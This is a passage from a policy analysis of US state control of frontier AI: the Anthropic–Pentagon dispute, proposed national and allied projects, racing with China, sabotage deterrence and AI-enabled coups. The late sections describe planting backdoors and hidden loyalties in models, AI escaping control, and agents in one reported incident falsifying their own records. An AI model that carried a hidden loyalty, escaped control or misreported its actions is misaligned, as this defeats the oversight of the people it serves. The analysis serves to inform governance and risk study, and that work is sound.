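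On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

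The full court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that a win before a small panel can be reversed by the full court.

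The dispute has closed the Pentagon market to Anthropic but left others open. In April, after an earlier pair of split rulings, MeriTalk reported that the company could not have Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. The August and September rulings point to much the same division. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

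Other officials have continued to work with the company. Anthropic signed the White House accord in September. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

So far, the Pentagon has changed its suppliers but has not made Anthropic drop its limits. If the September ruling stands, the government will be able to penalise a refusal without proving that the Defense Production Act lets it compel compliance. It could then use its purchasing power to achieve some of what a compulsory order would, with less legal difficulty. This would have the most effect on companies that depend on government business, and the least on a developer whose customers were mostly private and unconcerned about the label.

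### Designs for a state-led programme

Several writers have described what might replace these piecemeal pressures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would start a government AI project by about 2027 or 2028. He expected national security concerns to force the decision once officials saw how powerful AI was becoming. In his view, companies would probably join more or less voluntarily, through defence contracts or a joint venture, and the government would not have to nationalise them.

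The table compares his forecast with three proposed designs.

| Design | Who owns it | Who governs it | Who gets access | What happens to existing companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project in *Situational Awareness* | Companies and the state, perhaps in a joint venture | The executive and its security agencies | The state first, for defence | They merge their frontier work into the project |
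| Centralised national project | The state, with contractors | Project leaders under the president, subject to a safety board | Project staff, for uses that the board approves | Many of their staff join, and they may lose the compute for frontier training |
| Allied public-private partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Mainly the United States, after consulting the others | Members, with the United States first | They invest and share profits, then move their frontier training into the partnership |
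| Training-only project | One central body | Its managers, under close outside monitoring | Competing companies, which receive the basic model | They stop basic training and compete on applications |

One weakness of Aschenbrenner's wartime comparison is that the Manhattan Project didn't have to absorb a large private atomic industry. Frontier AI is already part of the search, cloud and software businesses of some of the world's biggest companies, so separating it would be slow and costly.

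#### A national project with seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes a centralised project as given and asks how to make it less dangerous. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and proposes seven features:

1. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings go through an emergency channel.
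2. Any technical employee can stop a training run, but a longer pause needs approval from more senior people. The president can also order a halt.
3. A civilian board of technical experts, with powers from Congress, can refuse to allow a large training run or a new internal use of a model.
4. One team audits the project's safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage.
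5. A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and plans for events such as the theft of a model, a threat of attack or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. A national laboratory develops ways to verify an international agreement that limits AI.
7. The project sets limits on how far AI may automate its research, and the board approves them.

The emergency channel has a precedent in CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, delivery times fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

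The design centres on the board, which would vote before training began, after the first phase of training, before staff used the model internally and before the model gained new permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president nominate members and the Senate confirm them, as with US nuclear safety officials. The board would judge only technical safety, and elected officials and diplomats would decide how to use the technology.

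She concedes that the project may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can produce adequate evidence for them. The project would then have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and she wants its leaders to remain free to abandon the goal. This conflicts with the usual reason for creating such a project, which is to finish first. A board with the legal power to refuse is therefore more useful than a general promise of caution, but Congress would have to write that power into law before the project was well under way.

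#### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States, democratic allies and leading companies build frontier models together. He takes the F-35 fighter programme as his template. The United States leads that programme, a private contractor builds the aircraft, and partner countries get different levels of access according to their contribution. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

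The partnership would start with a pilot. Members would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, build a data centre in the United States and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. Allies could use the models through an interface, or licensed organisations in each country could run copies under supervision.

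Companies would join the project gradually, as chip sales shifted toward it. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else for a set period. Private developers could later buy the older chips and build smaller models, or adapt the partnership's models. The government would not need to ban private frontier training by law, because companies outside the partnership could no longer get the hardware for it.

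Allies would have some influence even without a vote. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, so the United States would struggle to go ahead without them. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection, and Belfield doubts they could credibly threaten to start a rival project.

Belfield ranks the partnership above private development and a purely national project for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks a national project first for security and private development first for feasibility. These are his judgements from September 2024, when far fewer companies and investors had money at stake in the present arrangement.

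#### A project that only trains the basic model

A more limited design splits the work between one central project and more than five companies. The project would carry out pre-training, the first and most expensive phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and would test the model for catastrophic risks. The companies would then adapt the model to particular tasks, build products, sell access and test the safety of each use. The law would bar the central project from doing the companies' work.

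Customers would still have a choice of suppliers, and the project could not charge them monopoly prices. But the project would need to build and test AI research agents for its own work, so its staff would have the most capable systems before anyone else did. It is unclear whether outsiders could reliably hold the project to its narrow role. The project would also need a fair rule for sharing the basic model, because a company that received each new version a few months late could hardly compete.

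### The Genesis Mission

The United States already has a large national AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order called for scientific foundation models trained on federal research data and for AI agents that could test hypotheses. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the goal as a powerful scientific platform.

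The Genesis Mission is therefore a programme for applying AI to science. It involves training specialised models, but neither its stated aims nor its awards amount to a public effort to build general-purpose frontier models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) places the 18 newest projects, which brought the first year's total to 297, under the heading of "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The phrase follows the administration's current vocabulary and is not evidence that the department is building superintelligence.

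The funding per project is also small compared with the estimated cost of training a frontier model. In October the department announced $159 million for the second phase of the programme (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*), an average of about $13 million for each of the 12 projects selected. Belfield estimated in 2024 that one training run for a model of the GPT-5 generation would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

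Private developers supply much of the technology for the Genesis Mission. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributors. Several federal agencies also contribute to the mission, which *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) puts at $5 billion. The tech sector's $2.4 billion is almost half that amount.

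Genesis could still make a later frontier project easier, because it gives officials, national laboratories and developers practice in working together. Its head, Darío Gil, denies reports that his office has diverted research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The dispute suggests that even Genesis, which is much smaller than a frontier project would be, competes with ordinary science for money.

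### Whether a government could keep a developer at the frontier

Seizing a developer's chips, buildings and model weights would not give a government what the developer's researchers know from experience. According to jhallard, developers have no reliable recipe for a better model. Progress depends on many small judgements about which experiments to trust, and a few specialists may make the difference between a leading developer and an average one. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, so officials could not simply hand it to a more cooperative company.

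jhallard imagines what would happen if the government forced a developer to remove a model's safeguards. Staff comply but stop working late, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four essential researchers leave within a month. Investors begin to worry about political interference, and the company struggles to pay for the chips it has ordered. The government guarantees its debts in return for board seats and more classified work, which divides the staff into those with clearances and those without. In the end the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

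This is a thought experiment in which every step goes badly. Its best supporting case is Meta, which hired leading researchers at very high salaries but had not regained a place among the top American developers by early 2026. However, Meta hired individuals, whereas a takeover would start with complete teams. Whether researchers stayed would also depend on the project's purpose. Those who would resign over autonomous weapons might stay for a project with an independent safety board, and a war or an AI disaster could make many of them more willing to serve.

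The employees who matter most to a frontier developer could realistically resign. Many senior researchers are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the state took control of only one developer, they could move to another. A single project that had absorbed every frontier developer would leave them fewer alternatives in the United States, though they could still retire, work on smaller models or go abroad.

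A secret project would have trouble employing foreign researchers. A significant share of developers' staff hold visas or dual citizenship, and many government facilities admit only citizens. According to Belfield, the remaining staff could be vetted on their finances, sexual preferences and drug use, and might need permission to attend a conference abroad. They might also have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones or usual software. He expects these restrictions to severely affect recruitment and the speed of research.

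A project could reduce these losses by keeping only its most sensitive work in secure rooms and by fast-tracking clearances for trusted foreign staff. But centralisation would then improve security less, and security is one of the main reasons for having a single project.

Bureaucracy would do further harm if officials rewarded what they could measure. They can count benchmark scores, audit reports and completed forms, but they can't easily see which team will probably make the next advance. Defence contractors often win work because they employ people in the right district or have friends in Congress. The damage would be greatest in a project that served only the state, because a developer with many private customers would still have to build useful models to keep them.

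These obstacles will shrink if AI takes over more of the research. A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable people can lose its lead when they leave. A government could much more easily control a developer run by 15 executives, with AI doing most of the work, because it could replace or pressure the executives. This is why jhallard considers waiting the government's most promising strategy. AI already does a growing share of the research, so evidence from 2026 about staff may be a poor guide to a takeover attempted in 2028. No one knows whether the last few dozen researchers can be replaced.

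### What public money would add

The need for state funding is a weaker argument for nationalisation than it was for earlier state projects, because private investors already want to pay. According to jhallard, the AI industry had raised more than $100 billion by early 2026. Belfield estimates that buying the leading companies at market prices would cost the government trillions of dollars. That money would pay for existing assets without adding any new chips. Taking the companies without payment would bring years of lawsuits and strong political opposition. It could also damage the stock market, since technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500's value.

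Public spending may also replace private spending. Suppose investors would put $100 billion into data centres, and the government adds $50 billion and gains the right to direct the work. If investors withdraw half their money because they fear state control, the total is still $100 billion. The government's spending has given it control, but frontier developers have no more compute than they would have had without it.

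The state could add more in other ways, none of which requires ownership. It can speed up permits, secure land and electricity, and help protect data centres against foreign spies. It can also pay for work that earns little, such as safety research or tools to verify compliance with a treaty.

The case for public money would be stronger if costs grew beyond what private investors could fund. Belfield expected the data centre for a leading model to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, and he cites a forecast of a trillion-dollar cluster that would use 20% of American electricity. Few companies could take such a risk alone. Even then, a government could draw in private money by guaranteeing loans or promising to buy computing time, as it has done in other industries. Guarantees would leave taxpayers with the losses if demand for AI fell short, so Congress would have reason to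 ask for some control in return.

### State steering in China

China has more ways than the United States to direct a private company, so it may have less need to own one. It can use security reviews, model registration, data rules, state-owned partners and compute allocation. The Cairo Review calls this steering, and argues that Beijing will probably leave its developers formally private and build state structures around them.

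A state takeover would face similar feasibility problems in China. Chinese developers also depend on young specialists, commercial customers and open research networks, and a takeover could drive those specialists away or slow their work. A 2025 law reaffirmed the importance of private companies to the economy, and official plans emphasise better pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes.

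Outsiders may find it hard to tell steering from a state project. An American official who sees a Chinese developer receive state compute can't easily tell whether the developer is serving customers or the army. Chinese officials have the same difficulty when an American company that sells to the public also helps an intelligence agency search Chinese networks for weaknesses. Each government could conclude that the other already has a national project, even though the companies on both sides are still private.

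## What a single state-led project does to the race

If the US government merged the American developers into one project, other governments would no longer have to guess whether it had a national programme. The merger would stop the race between American companies, but its effect on the race with China is much harder to predict.

### The race at home

A single project has no domestic competitor to take its customers, and it bears all the danger that American development creates. Both reduce its incentive to hurry.

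Forethought expects the benefit of a single project to be smaller than it first appears. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other. Regulation might also slow separate companies, so a single project should be compared with several well-regulated companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and offer safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

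In Gan's model, a common rule ends the race between domestic companies as completely as a merger would, while leaving them independent. A merger therefore has a domestic advantage only if Congress can't pass or enforce such a rule. In their Forethought analysis, Hadshar and Davidson think regulation is feasible but say its failure is one of the main ways they could be wrong. They wrote in 2024, and Congress still hasn't passed a binding rule on frontier AI, so this worry has become more serious.

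Some supporters of a merger think it will happen anyway because training is getting more expensive. Hadshar and Davidson agree that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If a leading model costs $100 billion to train and customers will pay $250 billion for its services, two companies can split the market evenly and both profit. Competition law also makes monopolies harder to form, and a government that wants to be involved can use contracts and partnerships instead of a merger.

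### The race with China

Hadshar and Davidson argue that the further ahead the United States is, the less it needs to hurry. Going faster now could therefore let it slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they think extra time is most valuable. Merging the developers into one project could extend the lead by pooling their compute.

Gan's formula for arrival dates gives a rough estimate of the time a single project could save. If three equal developers pool their compute and devote the same share of it to research as before, the tripled compute shortens an 18-month takeoff to about 12.5 months. The project could use the 5.5 months saved for caution and still finish when the separate developers would have. This saving is large compared with the present lead, which the AI Futures Project puts at 4–8 months, but the calculation assumes that merged teams work as well as separate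 ones.

Forethought lists several effects that could cancel the gain. A large official project would probably be more bureaucratic, and it might produce fewer new ideas than several independent teams. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would also be a more tempting target for theft.

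A larger lead also doesn't help unless someone is willing to use it to proceed more carefully. A government that created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment, even if its lead gave it time to. A safety board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could refuse to approve the next training run, but its members would face the same political pressure.

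Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that the race with China would intensify. They could be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond, or if the merger went surprisingly smoothly.

### An illustration with the racing hurdle

The racing hurdle, the reduction in hazard that one more month of delay must bring before a developer accepts it, allows a rough comparison of these effects. Gan's model covers only domestic developers, so the calculation below is an illustration and not one of Gan's findings. It adds a foreign rival and makes four assumptions:

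- The rival is level with the American developers, competes for the same prize and would suffer from the same catastrophe.
- The prize is worth three times what each surviving competitor keeps, however many competitors there are.
- The merged project gains no speed from pooling compute.
- A one-year head start multiplies a competitor's odds of winning by about 2.5, as in Gan's baseline. If state backing makes the contest twice as decisive, it multiplies them by about 6.

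The result also depends on how the hazard changes with the number of projects. In Gan's main version, the total hazard at a given pace is the same regardless of the number of projects, so each project accounts for a smaller share when there are more. In an alternative version, each project adds a fixed amount of hazard.

| Competitors | Hurdle if total hazard is fixed | Hurdle if each project adds a fixed hazard |
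|---|---|---|
| Three American developers and one foreign rival | 10.6% a month | 8.0% a month |
| One merged project and one foreign rival | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| The same two, in a contest twice as decisive | 9.5% | 14.3% |

In the main version, the merger halves the hurdle, but a more decisive contest raises it almost to its original level. The benefit disappears if the contest becomes about 2.25 times as decisive. In the alternative version, the merger barely changes the hurdle, and a 7% increase in decisiveness cancels the benefit. The merger would still lower the total risk by reducing the number of dangerous projects, unless one very large project was as dangerous as the three it replaced.

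A contest between states is likely to be more decisive than one between companies, because a country that loses a military contest may get no second chance, while a company that releases its model a few months late can still win customers. But nobody has measured how decisive either contest is. The illustration shows only that having fewer competitors doesn't guarantee a slower race.

### Whether a race for superintelligence defeats itself

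Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a national race to superintelligence but argue that they count against racing. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the ability to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States has no reason to race if either assumption is false, and that a race is extremely dangerous if both are true.

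**War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. It might use cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not risk a nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race it.
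- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its data centres, electricity use and supply chains.
- The rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be close and the American project would have no time to spare for safety.

A bigger lead gives the project more time for caution but also gives the rival more reason to attack, so the lead created by a merger may be less comfortable than hoped. Katzke and Futerman find a similar problem with security. If China can steal the project's work, it can keep up, but if it can't, it may use force. They also cite a war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict. Players face no real consequences for attacking, so this is weak evidence of what real leaders would do.

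Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control must be more likely and more harmful if the military assumption is true, though they don't estimate how likely it is. It would be more harmful because a system that could defeat the strongest armies would be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. It would be more likely because the system would have to improve very rapidly, leaving little time to develop new ways of controlling it. With slower progress, rivals could keep up and no country would gain a decisive lead.

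Whoever controlled the system would have the same military advantage over the rest of their own country as over foreign rivals. They could use it to end democracy at home, even if the country had entered the race to defend democracy.

### The choice between racing and holding back

People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with payoffs like these:

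| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the United States, 2 for China |
| **The United States races** | 2 for the United States, 0 for China | 1 for each |

If p is the probability that the other country will hold back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

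The result depends heavily on how much a government values winning alone. If it valued that at 9 instead of 2, it would hold back only if p was above 50%. If it valued that at more than 10, it would race however much it trusted the other side, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The main disagreement is therefore about how much leaders value winning. Officials who think they can control superintelligence and keep their own institutions intact will value it highly, and the paper's argument will not persuade them to hold back.

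Katzke and Futerman also describe a rational government that builds superintelligence despite a 10% chance of losing control, because it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build it and considers the two outcomes equally bad. Inspections would change this decision if they reduced the chance of China building it to less than 10%.

Arms control often fails because inspections reveal other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, since a project would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. Their argument is less convincing now than it was in 2024, because frontier developers use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to do research, and AI increasingly does the research. An inspector would therefore have to examine what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

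If a private American company were about to build superintelligence, China would have the same reason to fear it. A state project makes the fear worse by announcing a national goal and bringing in the armed forces. But a government that runs the only project can stop it directly if the two countries reach an agreement.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect rivals to resist. They predict a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any country that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect others to sabotage its project. The argument has five steps:

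1. A country that alone had superintelligence could overpower every other country.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't.
3. They would see the project coming.
4. They could disable it, starting with covert sabotage and moving on to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, physical attacks.
5. Because of this threat, countries would avoid the most dangerous kinds of development.

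Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose an American project to monopolise superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that such projects are easy to disrupt because their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most developers have weak security, and rivals could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

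#### Doubts about the lead and the military advantage

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI deterrence would work like nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja report the pair's objection that the United States and China are probably only months apart, which makes it less likely that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could grow quickly once AI did all AI research by itself.

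Bauschard (2026, *The Race to What?*) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. If a slightly better model wouldn't bring dominance, rivals have less reason for sabotage, but the United States also has less reason for a crash programme.

#### Progress that rivals can't see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says that a country could miss the signs that its rival was about to pull ahead, or could mistake ordinary activity for a threat and attack needlessly. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Fully autonomous AI research, the activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, would be especially hard to see from outside.

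Rivals may also have little time to react. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence depends on a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before anyone builds superintelligence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, its author fears that autonomous research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. They say most projections range from months to years. Gan's baseline is between these views, but half of the capability gain comes in about the last three months of the takeoff. A rival would need to notice, decide and act within that time.

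#### Sabotage that fails or escalates

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because it would push the country towards less alarming methods and force it to spend money on defence. This is a smaller benefit than preventing a race. If a rival races anyway behind better defences, the other side may also have to accept defeat or use more force.

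The conflict with security is more serious. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to keep deterrence stable by not protecting their projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. But strong protection is one of the main arguments for a single project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable.

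Hendrycks and Khoja compare their idea to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an attack on an American or Chinese data centre would end.

They also reply, largely correctly, that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposals. A project that seeks dominance will probably fail if sabotage works, and if it doesn't, frightened rivals still have reasons to speed up or attack. The project gets the unchallenged lead its supporters want only if rivals notice too late or decide not to act, and even then it would have to control what it had built.

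### The atomic bomb and the missile gap

The usual model for a single project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists joined because they mistakenly believed they were racing Nazi Germany, where researchers had discovered nuclear fission. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and because it needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

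The Americans didn't know this. A reviewer in *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* finds that they could be confident only once they had access to German scientists, more than two years after the decision. The project also continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August, and Stalin then made a Soviet bomb a top priority.

A similar mistake followed the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. By 1961 new evidence showed that this "missile gap" did not exist. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, later wrote that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States about 40. Progressive Hub's *Sober assessment of hypersonic missile dangers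 needed not hyperbole* notes that the Kennedy administration continued the build-up even after learning this.

These cases support Hadshar and Davidson's worry that a project created to win a race is hard to stop. In both, the American effort continued after its original justification had gone. They are weaker evidence that fears about a rival are usually exaggerated, because people remember them for being mistakes. American officials also underestimated a rival. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested a bomb in 1949, much sooner than they had expected.

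#### Where the comparison fails

American officials like to compare the AI race to the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling it "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility, such as the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. But a chief executive's decision to release a model has no nuclear equivalent, because the harm comes later, when large numbers of people can use the model for their own purposes.

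A state-led AI project would also start from different conditions than the Manhattan Project did. Ord (2022) observes that the world is not on the brink of total war and that companies may compete where national programmes once did. China-US Focus adds that the wartime project was secret and had a clear goal, whereas AI talent, technology and money now move freely. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues that AI came out of private business, including search engines and advertising. The race would therefore already be under way when the state joined it.

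Tooze (2026) also warns in *Against historic normalization* that such comparisons are falsely comforting. People know that the nuclear arms race ended without a nuclear war, so the analogy suggests that the AI race will end well too.

The most important difference is what the United States knows about its rival. In 1942 it could not tell whether Germany had a serious bomb programme. Today anyone can download leading Chinese models, so the United States knows that China has capable developers. American officials could still be wrong about what those developers are trying to build, how far behind they are, and how they would respond to a national project.

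### What is known of China's approach

Estimates of the gap vary widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that it has narrowed from 12–14 months to about two or three, which is shorter than the AI Futures Project's estimate. If the lower figure is right, a merged American project would start with almost no time for caution, and most of any lead would have to come from pooled compute.

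A small gap doesn't show that China is racing towards superintelligence. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a more patient strategy, in which China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it accepts models that are one or two years behind and tries to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster than the United States does. If this is correct, an American crash programme would be a race to superintelligence against a country that is mainly competing to deploy AI. This is one commentator's interpretation, however, and China could change its plan if Washington announced that it was trying to build a decisive weapon.

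Access to chips is probably the strongest limit on a Chinese response. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that American export controls aim to deny China the computing power for advanced AI. If they work, China can't easily match a merged American project by merging its own developers. That is one of the conditions under which Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation might reduce racing. But if China can't catch up by building faster, it has more reason to steal or attack.

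Several writers think American fears about China's AI go beyond the evidence. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) questions how real the race is and recalls that American politicians called the release of a DeepSeek model in January 2025 a "Sputnik moment". The two governments are also discussing AI, and Trump and Xi Jinping were due to continue those talks at a summit in Shenzhen in November. Talks require little commitment, but they give each side a chance to find out what the other wants before it commits to a national project.

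### Whether allies or China should take part

An allied project would have more money, researchers and control over the chip supply than a purely American one. Burnham and Fixler (2025) argue that the Manhattan Project succeeded partly because the United States attracted scientists fleeing the Nazis and shared research openly with its closest allies, especially Britain. They see this as a model for pursuing powerful AI. This is a good argument that allies would speed up the project, but it doesn't show that the race with China would slow down.

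The partnership that Belfield proposes would still leave China outside, facing a stronger group of rivals. It might look less like a bid for American dominance, because several governments would have to agree on how to use the models, but Chinese leaders might equally see it as an alliance trying to contain them. Allies that supply essential chips or machines could insist on more caution, but only if they cared more about safety than about winning.

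Allies also need confidence that they will keep their access. In 1946, Congress cut off wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain, which then built its own bomb. An AI partnership that excluded its junior members from the best models could start another race in the same way.

A project that included China would change the result much more. If it were the only project in the world, it would have no one to race, and Gan's hurdle would fall to 0.25% a month, the same as under a common rule. The United States and China could get the same reduction in racing without building AI together if they could verify each other's compliance with such a rule. A joint project might be easier to monitor, because each country's staff would work inside it, but the two governments would have to share their most valuable research, which they would probably find harder to accept than inspections.

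### How much the number of projects matters

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the effects of a merger are very unclear and that no one should be confident it would be good. They tentatively think it would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They expect it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover only a little, since they think China would speed up and regulation could control much of the racing at home without a merger.

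They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who accepts the 75% in Gan's baseline would value any reduction in racing much more, but this favours a merger only if the merger slows the race overall. Someone could think the danger is extreme and still oppose a single project because of how China might respond.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that the design matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly or have strong limits on its power, and separate companies could face good regulation or rules that waste their time. One of their suggestions is to keep several companies but require a central body to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. That would let the government slow the domestic race without announcing a national bid for superintelligence.

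## Who gains power under each approach

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project mainly because they think it would concentrate power. But power could also become concentrated without one. Company heads, presidents and generals could all use AI to gain power, and each kind of intervention helps some of them and hinders others.

### How control of AI becomes power over people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies and workers who keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes in detail how AI could end this dependence. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at work such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, a level far beyond any system of the time.

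The simplest route to seizing power with AI is to replace the people who might refuse orders. If AI does the work of soldiers, whoever controls its instructions no longer has to persuade an army. The military could become willing to follow illegal orders even if nobody plans a coup. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Robots would not have to replace the whole army to make a coup possible, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

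Replacing civil servants with AI would remove a less visible check on a leader's power. Governments often leave some of their legal powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws against every political opponent, with no official to object or tell a journalist.

Exclusive access to the strongest models gives people power even if the army and civil service are still staffed by humans. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI made research four times as fast, a three-month delay would give insiders a lead worth a year of progress at the old pace. A company's employees need the best models now because they do the research, but once AI does most of it, the chief executive could limit access to a few people on security grounds.

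Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could run millions or billions of expert-level AI workers, if each needed no more computing power than a human brain. Whoever directed them could plan election campaigns, search for legal loopholes or hack into military systems with far more skilled labour than any opponent had.

Someone could also build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve its users while working for one person. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes this from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger. A model with a sophisticated hidden loyalty would need no trigger, because it would look for chances to help that person in any situation. Backdoors are already practical. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of very different sizes.

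Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence for this, but may soon have them. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because hundreds of agents worked together and some falsified their own records, although nobody had trained them to secretly serve anyone.

A developer's chief executive is best placed to plant such a loyalty, and could have AI researchers build it into the next model. That model would pass it on to its successors, one of which might eventually run military systems. Outside auditors might miss it if their own AI was much weaker than the developer's.

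Finally, a company might become rich enough to challenge the state. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a developer automates its own workforce, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots build an army of drones. Forethought thinks such a build-up could be fast and secret because it would need no human workers. But factories need land, electricity and materials, so inspectors would be more likely to notice the build-up than to find a hidden loyalty.

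Wealth from AI could also make a government less accountable. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work, as some oil-rich states do.

Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so these scenarios are forecasts. They depend on two conditions that a policy can affect: AI replacing people in the jobs where refusing to cooperate matters most, and one group having much better AI than everyone else.

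### The four approaches compared

| Approach | Who decides | Who can refuse | Who can see | Who has access to the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
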